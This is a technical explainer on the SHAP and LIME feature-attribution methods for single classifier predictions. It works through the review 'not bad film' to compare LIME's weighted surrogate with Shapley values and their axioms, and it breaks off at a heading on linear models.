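# SHAP and LIME: explaining single predictions of deep network classifiers

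## Explaining a single prediction of a classifier

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Both take one input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a table row, and the score a trained model gives it. They assign each part of the input, or feature, an attribution, which is a number for that feature's share in the score. A feature can be a table column, a word, a pixel or a superpixel, which is a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels treated as one unit. An attribution is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if the feature lowered it.

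*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms from the patient's record, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the disease. Such lists can also reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In one case the paper recalls, the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that relies on the ID number will pass validation and fail in the clinic, but the fault is easy to notice when the explanation lists the number as a top reason for the prediction.

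### What a deep network computes

Given an input, a classifier assigns a score or probability to each possible class. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, write the classifier as a mapping f: A → [0,1]^|C|, where A is the set of possible inputs and C the set of classes. Explaining a prediction starts with choosing one class, usually the predicted one, and from then on f(x) stands for the score of that class alone.

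In a deep network, f is a long chain of simple steps. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image or a vector for each word or word fragment of a text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative sum with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions or billions, until the scores fit the labelled examples. Anyone who has the model file can read every weight and repeat the arithmetic.

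Reading the weights explains a prediction only when the model is simple. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) gives the example of a linear model, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and so average zero. For the input (1/2, 1/3), the first feature contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the second contributes −3 × 1/3 = −1. These cancel, so the prediction equals the model's average, 4. One coefficient can describe the contribution of x₁ because that contribution does not depend on the value of x₂.

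A deep network has no single coefficient that gives a word's effect on the score. A weight in the first layer feeds sums that the next nonlinear step may or may not pass on, depending on the rest of the input, so the same word can raise the score in one sentence and lower it in another. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, whereas a deep network needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Ribeiro and colleagues also observe that nobody can follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even when every weight can be inspected.

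Another possible approach is to interpret the units inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, have tried this for years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an early obstacle, which was that single neurons respond to several kinds of features at once. Researchers still dispute how serious this obstacle is. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses recent work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that most neurons in the language models it examined have a single describable role. But knowing each neuron's role would not be enough to explain a single prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing gap between what networks can do and what anyone understands about how they do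 it. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team at Anthropic, which had long aimed to understand network mechanisms fully, now puts more weight on research that can help safety work within about 18 months.

### Attribution from the outside

In their basic forms, SHAP and LIME are local, which means that each explanation applies to one prediction and may not hold for another. A feature that matters greatly across a whole dataset may be irrelevant to a particular input, and vice versa. Both methods are applied after training and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. They are also model-agnostic, which means that they treat the classifier as a black box, change the input and record what happens to the output. A bank that replaces one type of model with another can therefore keep its explanation method. However, a model-agnostic method cannot exploit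 anything specific to the model, and some faster versions of SHAP give up this generality to use the network's internals.

Barez and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME identify which inputs matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference data. These associations become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state those assumptions. In the flu example, a large attribution for "headache" concerns the model's score and is not evidence that a painkiller would make flu less likely.

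To find out what a feature contributes, a black-box method has to remove it, but most classifiers cannot accept an input with missing features. A mask and a baseline solve this problem. A mask is a list with one entry per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 removes it. A baseline is the input, or set of inputs, that supplies values for the removed features, such as grey for a patch of an image or a column's average for a table. With text, the analyst can delete words instead. *SVARM-IQ* (2024), a paper on estimating how features act in combination, does this with DistilBERT, a compact language network whose training included film reviews. The network receives the shortened sentence and returns a rating between −1 and 1. A rule like this, which determines the model's output for every set of kept features, is called a value function.

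The features in the mask can differ from the numbers that the network processes. For example, a text network computes with long vectors that a reader can't interpret, while the mask records only whether each word is present.

An additive explanation is then a formula that takes a mask and returns an approximate score:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, with the sum running from i = 1 to M.

Here M is the number of features, z′ is the mask, and z′ᵢ is its entry for feature i. The constant φ₀ is the score with every feature removed, or an estimate of it. The attribution of feature i is φᵢ, which is included in the sum only when the mask keeps that feature. The formula g is a surrogate model, a simple approximation of the classifier near one input. When the mask keeps every feature, g equals φ₀ plus all the attributions. In SHAP, this total must equal f(x), whereas in LIME the aim is only a close fit. Lundberg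 and Lee showed that six methods then in use, including LIME, share this form but compute the φᵢ differently.

### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier rates film reviews from 0 to 1, where 1 means "certainly positive", and gives the review "not bad film" a score of 0.8. Each of the three words can be kept or masked, so there are eight possible masks. The scores below are fictitious.

| Words kept | Mask (not, bad, film) | Score for "positive" |
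|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| not | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| bad | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |
| film | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |
| not, film | 1, 0, 1 | 0.4 |
| bad, film | 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| not, bad, film | 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 |

The word "film" never changes the score. Four pairs of rows differ only in that word, and the two scores in each pair are equal. Any reasonable method should give "film" an attribution of zero.

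The effect of "bad" is harder to summarize because it depends on whether "not" is present. On its own, "bad" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, but beside "not" it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8. Deleting "bad" from the full review therefore lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, while deleting only "not" lowers it to 0.1.

These drops don't work as attributions, because 0.7 for "not", 0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "film" add up to 1.1, while the full review scores only 0.3 more than an empty one. Deleting one word at a time counts the effect of the combination "not bad" twice, once for each word. The same procedure can also count too little. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true. The result is still certain when either 1 is hidden, so removing one at a time gives both an attribution of zero. They instead examine every subset of the features, which gives the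 two values equal, positive contributions.

An additive formula also cannot reproduce the whole table. The first four rows force φ₀ = 0.5, −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "film". With these values, g predicts 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 for "not bad", but the classifier gives 0.8. Other values would fit that row better and some other row worse. The missing 0.8 is an interaction, an effect that the two words have only together. One number per word cannot represent it, so LIME and SHAP both have to compromise. LIME picks the numbers that best fit a weighted sample of masks, and SHAP averages the change that each word makes over all orders in which the words could be added.

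Real networks behave in much the same way. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller convolutional network, trained from scratch, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. They measured the interactions between words and found a positive one between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative ones in the smaller network, such as that between "movie" and "bad". A correct explanation therefore has to differ between the two models, even though the sentence and its meaning to an English speaker are the same. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model does, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

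A single number per word can mislead even when the method works as designed. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, show a film review that the language network BERT rated positive, although LIME gave most of its words a negative influence. The positive rating again came from the pair "not" and "bad". *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) argues that deep networks probably contain many strong interactions between features, since they are good at building combinations of simpler features.

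### Origins

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together when some contribute more than others. It became what Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory". Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", meaning what the player adds, on average, to a randomly formed group.

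In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to classifiers, treating features as the players and the change in the prediction as the earnings. Their first example is a passenger on the *Titanic*. A simple probabilistic model gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The increase comes from her being a woman. Her third-class ticket lowers the prediction, and being an adult lowers it slightly. The time needed to go through all subsets of features doubles with each additional feature, so they estimated the contributions from random samples. In a 2013 paper, they made the sampling more efficient, added a way to average a feature's contributions over many inputs, and tested with 122 students whether such explanations help people understand a model.

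Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME without using game theory. They wanted an explanation short enough for a person to read and accurate near the input in question, so they fitted a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked inputs. Lundberg and Lee then connected LIME to the game-theoretic approach, first in a short paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (November 2016), and the next year in the paper that gave SHAP its name. They proved that, once the value function is fixed, only one additive explanation has a certain set of desirable properties, and that its attributions are Shapley values. LIME's regression produces the same numbers if its weights are suitably changed.

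### Kinds of evidence

A sensible appearance is weak evidence that an explanation is right. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe how neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard statistics of the day, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Attribution methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

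Proofs and tests with known answers provide better evidence on SHAP and LIME. Proofs are the most general, since they hold for every classifier that meets their assumptions, but a user cannot learn from a proof how closely a given network meets them. In tests with known answers, researchers construct the data or the classifier so that they know in advance which features matter and can count the explanation's errors. It is unclear whether a method that passes on an artificial case will also pass on an ordinary one.

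For ordinary networks, the correct explanation is not known, so researchers measure the quality of explanations indirectly. Faithfulness scores measure, for example, how far the prediction falls when the features with the largest attributions are removed, but it is hard to define what removing a feature means. Stability measurements show whether a repeated run or a slightly different input gives a similar explanation, but even a perfectly stable method can be wrong every time.

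Experiments with people test whether someone who has the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better, catches more of its mistakes or makes better decisions. In these tasks, a persuasive but false explanation can do harm that technical scores don't measure. Counts from literature reviews show how widely researchers use and study the two methods, but little about the methods' quality. Reports from hospitals, banks and security teams cover real classifiers with real stakes. They can document a fault that people found using an explanation, but few include a comparison group that worked without one.

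## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the input, records the classifier's score each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which parts are hidden. The model's coefficients are the attributions.

### Drawing the masks

The analyst first defines the features. In a text, these are usually the distinct words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are regions outlined by a segmentation algorithm. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes segmentation as the step that defines the regions an explanation can refer to. If one superpixel covers both a dog's ear and the wall behind it, LIME assigns a single weight to the two together.

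Tabular data needs preparation, because a number such as an age is neither present nor absent. According to *lime package*, the documentation of the official software, LIME by default sorts each numerical column into quartiles. The mask entry for age is then 1 if a randomly drawn age falls in the same quartile as the original. The attribution applies to a range such as "age between 28 and 38", and a person of 39 may get a different attribution.

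LIME then draws random masks z′ and turns each into an input z that the classifier can read. The blog post *LIME*, which accompanied the method's release in 2016, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as an example. Its altered versions include "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and "I hate". The classifier scores every version.

The official software draws masks differently for texts and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that for a text, the software first picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten disappear. Another setting treats each position in the text as a separate feature, and the documentation reserves it for classifiers that use word order, as most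 deep text networks do. For an image, the software hides each superpixel independently with probability one half.

### Fitting the surrogate

The next step is to find a simple model g that imitates the classifier f near the input x. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) as the model that minimizes a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

G is the family of models that the analyst considers simple enough to read, such as linear models or short decision trees. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear models the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks:

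L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight πₓ(z) makes the fit local by counting errors on inputs that resemble x more than errors on distant ones. It is an exponential kernel, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel's width, or bandwidth. The original input has distance zero and weight 1. The weight falls off quickly when the bandwidth is small, and all samples count about equally when it is very large. Sarpong and Commey describe this locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs may stand in for nearby ones, not just a matter of geometry.

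The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. In the original paper it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing a huge number of subsets, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation called K-Lasso. It first selects features with lasso, a linear regression with an added penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. Under a heavy penalty all coefficients are zero, and as the penalty weakens, features enter the model one after another until K are selected. K-Lasso then discards the lasso coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk, and refits the selected features by weighted least squares.

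The official LIME software offers K-Lasso only as an option, so anyone who runs LIME today probably doesn't use it. The software defaults to ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients. This penalty shrinks the coefficients but rarely sets one to exactly zero, so a separate step has to select the features that appear in the explanation.

### The default settings

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analyse the image version of LIME with its default settings. The table compares these settings with the defaults for text and tabular data.

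| Setting | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | superpixels from the quickshift algorithm | distinct words | columns, with numbers sorted into quartiles |
| Replacement for a removed feature | mean colour of the superpixel | none (deletion) | random value based on the training data |
| Choice of mask | keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 | draws the number of removed words first | depends on the random values |
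| Number of samples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Surrogate | ridge regression | ridge regression | ridge regression |
| Features shown | five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients | up to ten words | up to ten columns |

Quickshift groups pixels that are close to each other in both position and colour. The cosine distance depends on the angle between a mask and the mask that keeps everything. If a mask removes s of M features, this distance is 1 − √(1 − s/M), and the weight of the sample is

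π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/M))² / (2 · 0.25²)).

The weight therefore depends on how many features the mask removes, not on which ones, so removing a patch of sky lowers the weight as much as removing a face.

Many users keep these settings. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of lung-cancer classifiers, still used 1,000 samples and the default quickshift segmentation. Some of the values have little theory behind them. Few readers of an explanation ever see the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their text examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction (a negative coefficient) at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and for it (a positive coefficient) above 0.2.

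### The three-word example

The review "not bad film" is short enough to work through by hand. The calculation below uses each of the eight masks once, with the image kernel and no penalty. Fair coin tosses make all eight masks equally likely, so a large random sample would give nearly the same result. The last column contains the fitted surrogate's scores.

| Words kept | Words removed (s) | Weight | Classifier's score | Surrogate's score |
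|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| not, film | 1 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| bad, film | 1 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| not | 2 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| bad | 2 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| film | 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| none | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

For one removed word, for instance, the cosine distance is 1 − √(2/3) ≈ 0.184, and exp(−0.184²/0.125) ≈ 0.76.

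The following formula reproduces the classifier's eight scores exactly, with each word standing for its mask entry:

f = 0.5 − 0.1·not − 0.4·bad + 0.8·(not × bad)

A linear surrogate can reproduce everything except the product, which is 1 only when both "not" and "bad" are present. Weighted least squares replaces the product with its best linear approximation, −0.627 + 0.769·not + 0.769·bad + 0.008·film. The product has a coefficient of 0.8, so this approximation adds 0.8 × 0.769 ≈ 0.615 to the coefficients of "not" and "bad". The attribution of "not" is then −0.1 + 0.615 ≈ 0.52 and that of "bad" is −0.4 + 0.615 ≈ 0.22, while "film" gets 0.8 × 0.008 ≈ 0.01. The constant φ₀ is very close to zero.

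LIME gives "bad" a positive attribution, although the word lowers the score on its own. This happens because the full review and the three masks that remove a single word hold 82% of the total weight. Within this group, both "not" and "bad" raise the score, because removing either one breaks up the phrase "not bad". The masks "film" and "none", which are needed to show that "bad" lowers the score on its own, have weights of only 0.24 and 0.0003. The surrogate misses both of their scores by about 0.5, but these errors add little to the weighted error it minimizes.

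A different bandwidth would change the result. If only the four heaviest masks counted, the surrogate could match them perfectly, with weights of 0.7 for "not", 0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "film", which are the drops from deleting each word on its own. If all eight masks counted equally, "not" would get 0.3 and "bad" exactly 0. The default lies between these extremes. None of the three answers is wrong, because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes around the same review.

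The classifier ignores "film", so the word's small number is an artefact. The surrogate cannot represent the interaction, and with these unequal weights, giving "film" a small number slightly reduces the remaining error. A limit of K = 2 would remove "film" from the list. The text version of LIME would give different numbers for this review because it draws its masks differently.

A user can read the coefficients as a forecast of how the probability changes when words are removed. The blog post does this with a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity". The classifier gave one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP", from the message header, had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, so the surrogate forecast a probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without them. The classifier's probability fell to roughly that value when they were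 removed. The same arithmetic works badly for the three-word review. It gives 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 for the review without "not", whereas the classifier gives 0.1.

### Explaining an image classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on Inception, an image network trained by Google, with a photograph that contained an acoustic guitar. The network's three most probable classes were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME explains each class separately, so they obtained three explanations of the photograph, each showing K = 10 superpixels with the rest of the image greyed out. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the mistake was understandable, because acoustic and electric guitars have similar fretboards, and that this was a reason to trust the network more.

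In another demonstration, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, explained why Inception gave a picture of a tree frog some probability of being a pool table. The highlighted regions included the frog's eyes and hands, which the researchers likened to billiard balls on a green background. LIME supplied only the regions, and the resemblance to billiard balls is the researchers' interpretation. The same regions would fit other explanations, such as the network reacting to the green alone.

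In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. With 5,000 samples, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. These times depend on the number of masks and how long the classifier takes to process each altered input, not on the size of the training set, so large networks are slow to explain.

LIME's samples are also further from the original for images than for the three-word review. With three words, one mask in eight keeps them all. Garreau and Mardaoui found that quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. If a fair coin decides whether to keep each of 60 superpixels, about 97% of masks remove between 22 and 38 of them, so practically no sample looks much like the original. The weights of these typical samples range only from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the kernel does little to make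 the explanation local. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) object in *GLIME* that an explanation cannot count as local if the samples are far from the input, whatever their weights.

Tan and colleagues also describe a much more severe problem with the weights, which occurs when the kernel uses the Euclidean distance between masks and the bandwidth stays at 0.25. A mask that removes half of 20 superpixels then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all samples have negligible weight, so the ridge penalty dominates and pushes the attributions towards zero. With the cosine distance, the software's default, the same mask has a weight of 0.5. With 1,000 samples, these weights easily outweigh the penalty, so Garreau and Mardaoui could ignore it in their analysis. A bandwidth of 0.25 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*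 (2026) recommends that researchers who use LIME on tissue images report the kernel width, the segmentation and the sampling settings.

### What a linear surrogate can miss

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded two limits in the original paper. One is that the features may be unable to express the model's reason. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. By default, LIME also fills each masked superpixel with its mean colour, which in a sepia photograph is still sepia. Every masked version therefore keeps the tone, so masking cannot reveal that the model relies on it.

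The other limit is that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The phrase "not bad" is a small example. More samples would not help there, because the calculation already includes every possible mask. A more flexible surrogate could help. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with one that can represent combinations of features, but the resulting explanation is harder to read than a list of numbers.

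Users can at least check how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating the fit from the sampled masks and showing it with the explanation. The official software returns an R² value, the share of the weighted variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. For the three-word review, R² is about 0.71. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies networks that predict people's judgments of image authenticity, computes the fit for every image and uses it to interpret the LIME maps. A good fit is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the coefficients. In the sepia case, a surrogate could match the scores of all masked photographs and still provide no information about the tone.

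### Choosing which predictions to explain

Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME ("submodular pick") to give users a view of the model as a whole by selecting a small, varied set of explanations to read. It first explains many inputs and arranges the absolute coefficients in a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. A feature's importance is the square root of its column's sum, so features that matter in many explanations rank high. SP-LIME then looks for as many inputs as the user is willing to read, aiming for explanations that together cover the features with the greatest total importance. Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME builds one step by step, each time adding the input that contributes the most new importance. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,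 of the best possible coverage. By default, the software draws 1,000 inputs and returns five explanations. The method suits text and tables, where the same word or column recurs across inputs. Superpixels do not recur across images in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested colour histograms as one possible way to compare them, but left the question open.

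## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

In LIME, the kernel weights each masked version of the input. SHAP instead uses the Shapley value, which treats the features as players in a game. The total to be divided among them is the score of the full input minus the score with every feature removed. For the review "not bad film", SHAP divides 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 among the three words.

### Orders of arrival

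The Shapley value is based on adding words one at a time to an empty review. A word's marginal contribution is the change in score when it is added. This change depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders (six for three words).

| Order of arrival | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
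| film, not, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0** | **0** |

In the fourth row, for example, adding "bad" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, adding "not" raises it to 0.8, and adding "film" leaves it unchanged. The changes in every row add up to 0.3, so the averages do too.

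The word "bad" gets an attribution of zero, although deleting it from the full review lowers the score by 0.4. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 if "not" has not been added yet, and raises it by 0.4 if "not" is already there. Each happens in half of the orders, so the effects cancel. "Film" also gets zero, but it never changes the score. A reader who sees only the three attributions cannot tell that "bad" affects the score and "film" does not.

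LIME gave "bad" 0.22 from the same eight scores because its kernel gives more weight to masks close to the full review. The Shapley value averages over the whole range from the empty review to the full one and gives both effects of "bad" the same weight.

With many features, listing every order is wasteful, because many orders lead to the same comparison. The usual formula groups them:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum running over every set S of features that does not contain i.

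Here M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are kept. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S are added before feature i, since they can be added in |S|! orders and the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! orders. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to S. For "not", the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for {bad} and {film}, and 1/3 for {bad, film}. The result is (1/3)(−0.1) + (1/6)(0.7) + (1/6)(−0.1) + (1/3)(0.7) = 0.3. With 20 features the formula needs about a million scores, so practical versions of SHAP only estimate the result.

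*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes another way to compute the same numbers. A group's Harsanyi dividend is what the group adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. In the review, "not" has a dividend of −0.1, "bad" has −0.4, and the pair has 0.8. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members, so "not" gets −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.

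### The properties behind the formula

Lundberg and Lee justify these numbers with three properties that an additive explanation should have. Let x′ be the mask of the original input, fₓ(z′) the score of the input under mask z′, and z′∖i the mask z′ with feature i removed.

Local accuracy means that the constant and the attributions add up to the score:

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ.

Game theorists call the same requirement efficiency, because the players share out everything they earned.

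Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets nothing:

if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0.

This matters if, for instance, the mask has an entry for every word in a dictionary. In the three-word example all features are present, so the property holds automatically.

Consistency compares two models, f and f′. If a feature contributes at least as much in f′ as in f, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in f′:

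if f′ₓ(z′) − f′ₓ(z′∖i) ≥ fₓ(z′) − fₓ(z′∖i) for every z′, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x).

Lundberg and Lee's first theorem is that, for a fixed value function, only the Shapley values have all three properties. It adapts a result that Young proved in 1985 for cooperative games. Young also required symmetry, which means that two features get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in every group. Lundberg and Lee incorrectly argued that consistency implies symmetry. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample, a rule that uses one fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. In the review, the order "film", "bad", "not" gives these words attributions of 0, −0.4 and 0.7. The attributions add up to 0.3, and the rule satisfies missingness and consistency, but they are not the Shapley values. Van Batenburg then proves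 the theorem with symmetry as a fourth property. The three-property version still appears in the literature, for instance in the survey by Sarpong and Commey.

Shapley's 1953 proof uses efficiency, symmetry and two other axioms. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the score. Additivity requires that when two value functions are added, their attributions add too. Sarpong and Commey outline why only one rule meets all four axioms. They start with simple games whose value is 1 if every feature in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and those inside get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function that starts at zero is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its attributions. The weights are the dividends from the previous calculation.

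The argument covers one score at a time, but a classifier produces a score for every class. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any method satisfying the axioms must explain each output separately.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only once someone has chosen the value function. The scores in the example come from deleting words. An analyst could instead replace each removed word with a neutral placeholder, which would probably produce a different set of eight scores and therefore different Shapley values. Both sets of attributions would satisfy every property, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

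Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several value functions in use and find that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They also note that the axioms constrain the value function v, not the model f. A conditional value function, which fills in removed features consistently with the kept ones, can give a large attribution to a feature the model never uses. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because keeping that feature changes v. Il Idrissi and colleagues likewise consider the value function the most important choice, since no rule for dividing the total can correct a poor one.

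Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which takes the values of removed features from a single baseline input. They add axioms about the model itself. For example, measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius must not change its attribution. Their uniqueness result covers both the value function and the division among features, although the analyst still has to choose the baseline.

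### Shapley values from LIME's regression

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem connects the Shapley value to LIME. If LIME's regression uses all masks, no complexity penalty and a particular set of weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values. These weights are the Shapley kernel:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)).

Here s is the number of features the mask keeps, and C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s of the M features. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, so the surrogate must match both scores exactly. This fixes φ₀ at the score without any features and makes the attributions add up to the score with all features minus φ₀. Van Batenburg gives a full proof, which Lundberg and Lee's paper lacks.

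In the three-word example, the two exact matches require φ₀ = 0.5 and φ(not) + φ(bad) + φ(film) = 0.3. The other six masks have equal weights, since 2/(3 · 1 · 2) and 2/(3 · 2 · 1) are both 1/3. When the three attributions add up to 0.3, the squared errors on these masks add up to

(φ(not) + 0.1)² + (φ(not) − 0.7)² + (φ(bad) + 0.4)² + (φ(bad) − 0.4)² + 2φ(film)².

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when φ(not) is 0.3, halfway between −0.1 and 0.7. Likewise, φ(bad) is 0, halfway between −0.4 and 0.4, and φ(film) is also 0. These values already add up to 0.3, so they solve the regression, and they match the average over orders.

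Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric. With 15 features, for example, it gives a weight of 1/15 both to a mask that keeps only one feature and to a mask that removes only one. LIME's default image kernel gives these masks weights of about 0.01 and 0.99. The Shapley kernel gives its smallest weights to masks that keep about half of the features, but these masks are by far the most numerous.

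KernelSHAP, the estimation method that follows from this theorem, is therefore a special case of LIME's regression. But SHAP as a whole generalises LIME, because Lundberg and Lee define target values for all additive explanations and treat LIME and the other existing methods as approximations to them. Regression is only one way to compute these values.

With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy. Its constant and coefficients for the review add up to 0.74 instead of 0.8. It also violates consistency. The word "film" never changes this classifier's score, and it would never change the score of a classifier that gives every review 0.5. Consistency therefore requires the word to have the same attribution in both models, but LIME gives it about 0.01 in the first and zero in the second.

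Counting all eight masks equally gives the same coefficients as SHAP for this review, but it also fails local accuracy, because the constant is 0.3 and the total is only 0.6. These coefficients are Banzhaf values, which are an alternative to Shapley values that give every group of other features the same weight. The two agree here because no more than two words interact at a time. If the score were 1 only when three words appeared together, and 0 otherwise, each word would have a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, which would leave a quarter of the score unassigned.

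Whether these violations matter depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a user wants to know how far the score would fall if one word were missing from the full review. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.7, while LIME's coefficient is 0.52 and SHAP's is 0.3. Deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4, while LIME's coefficient is 0.22 and SHAP's is 0. LIME is closer for both words, even though only SHAP's coefficients add up to the exact total.

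### Linear models

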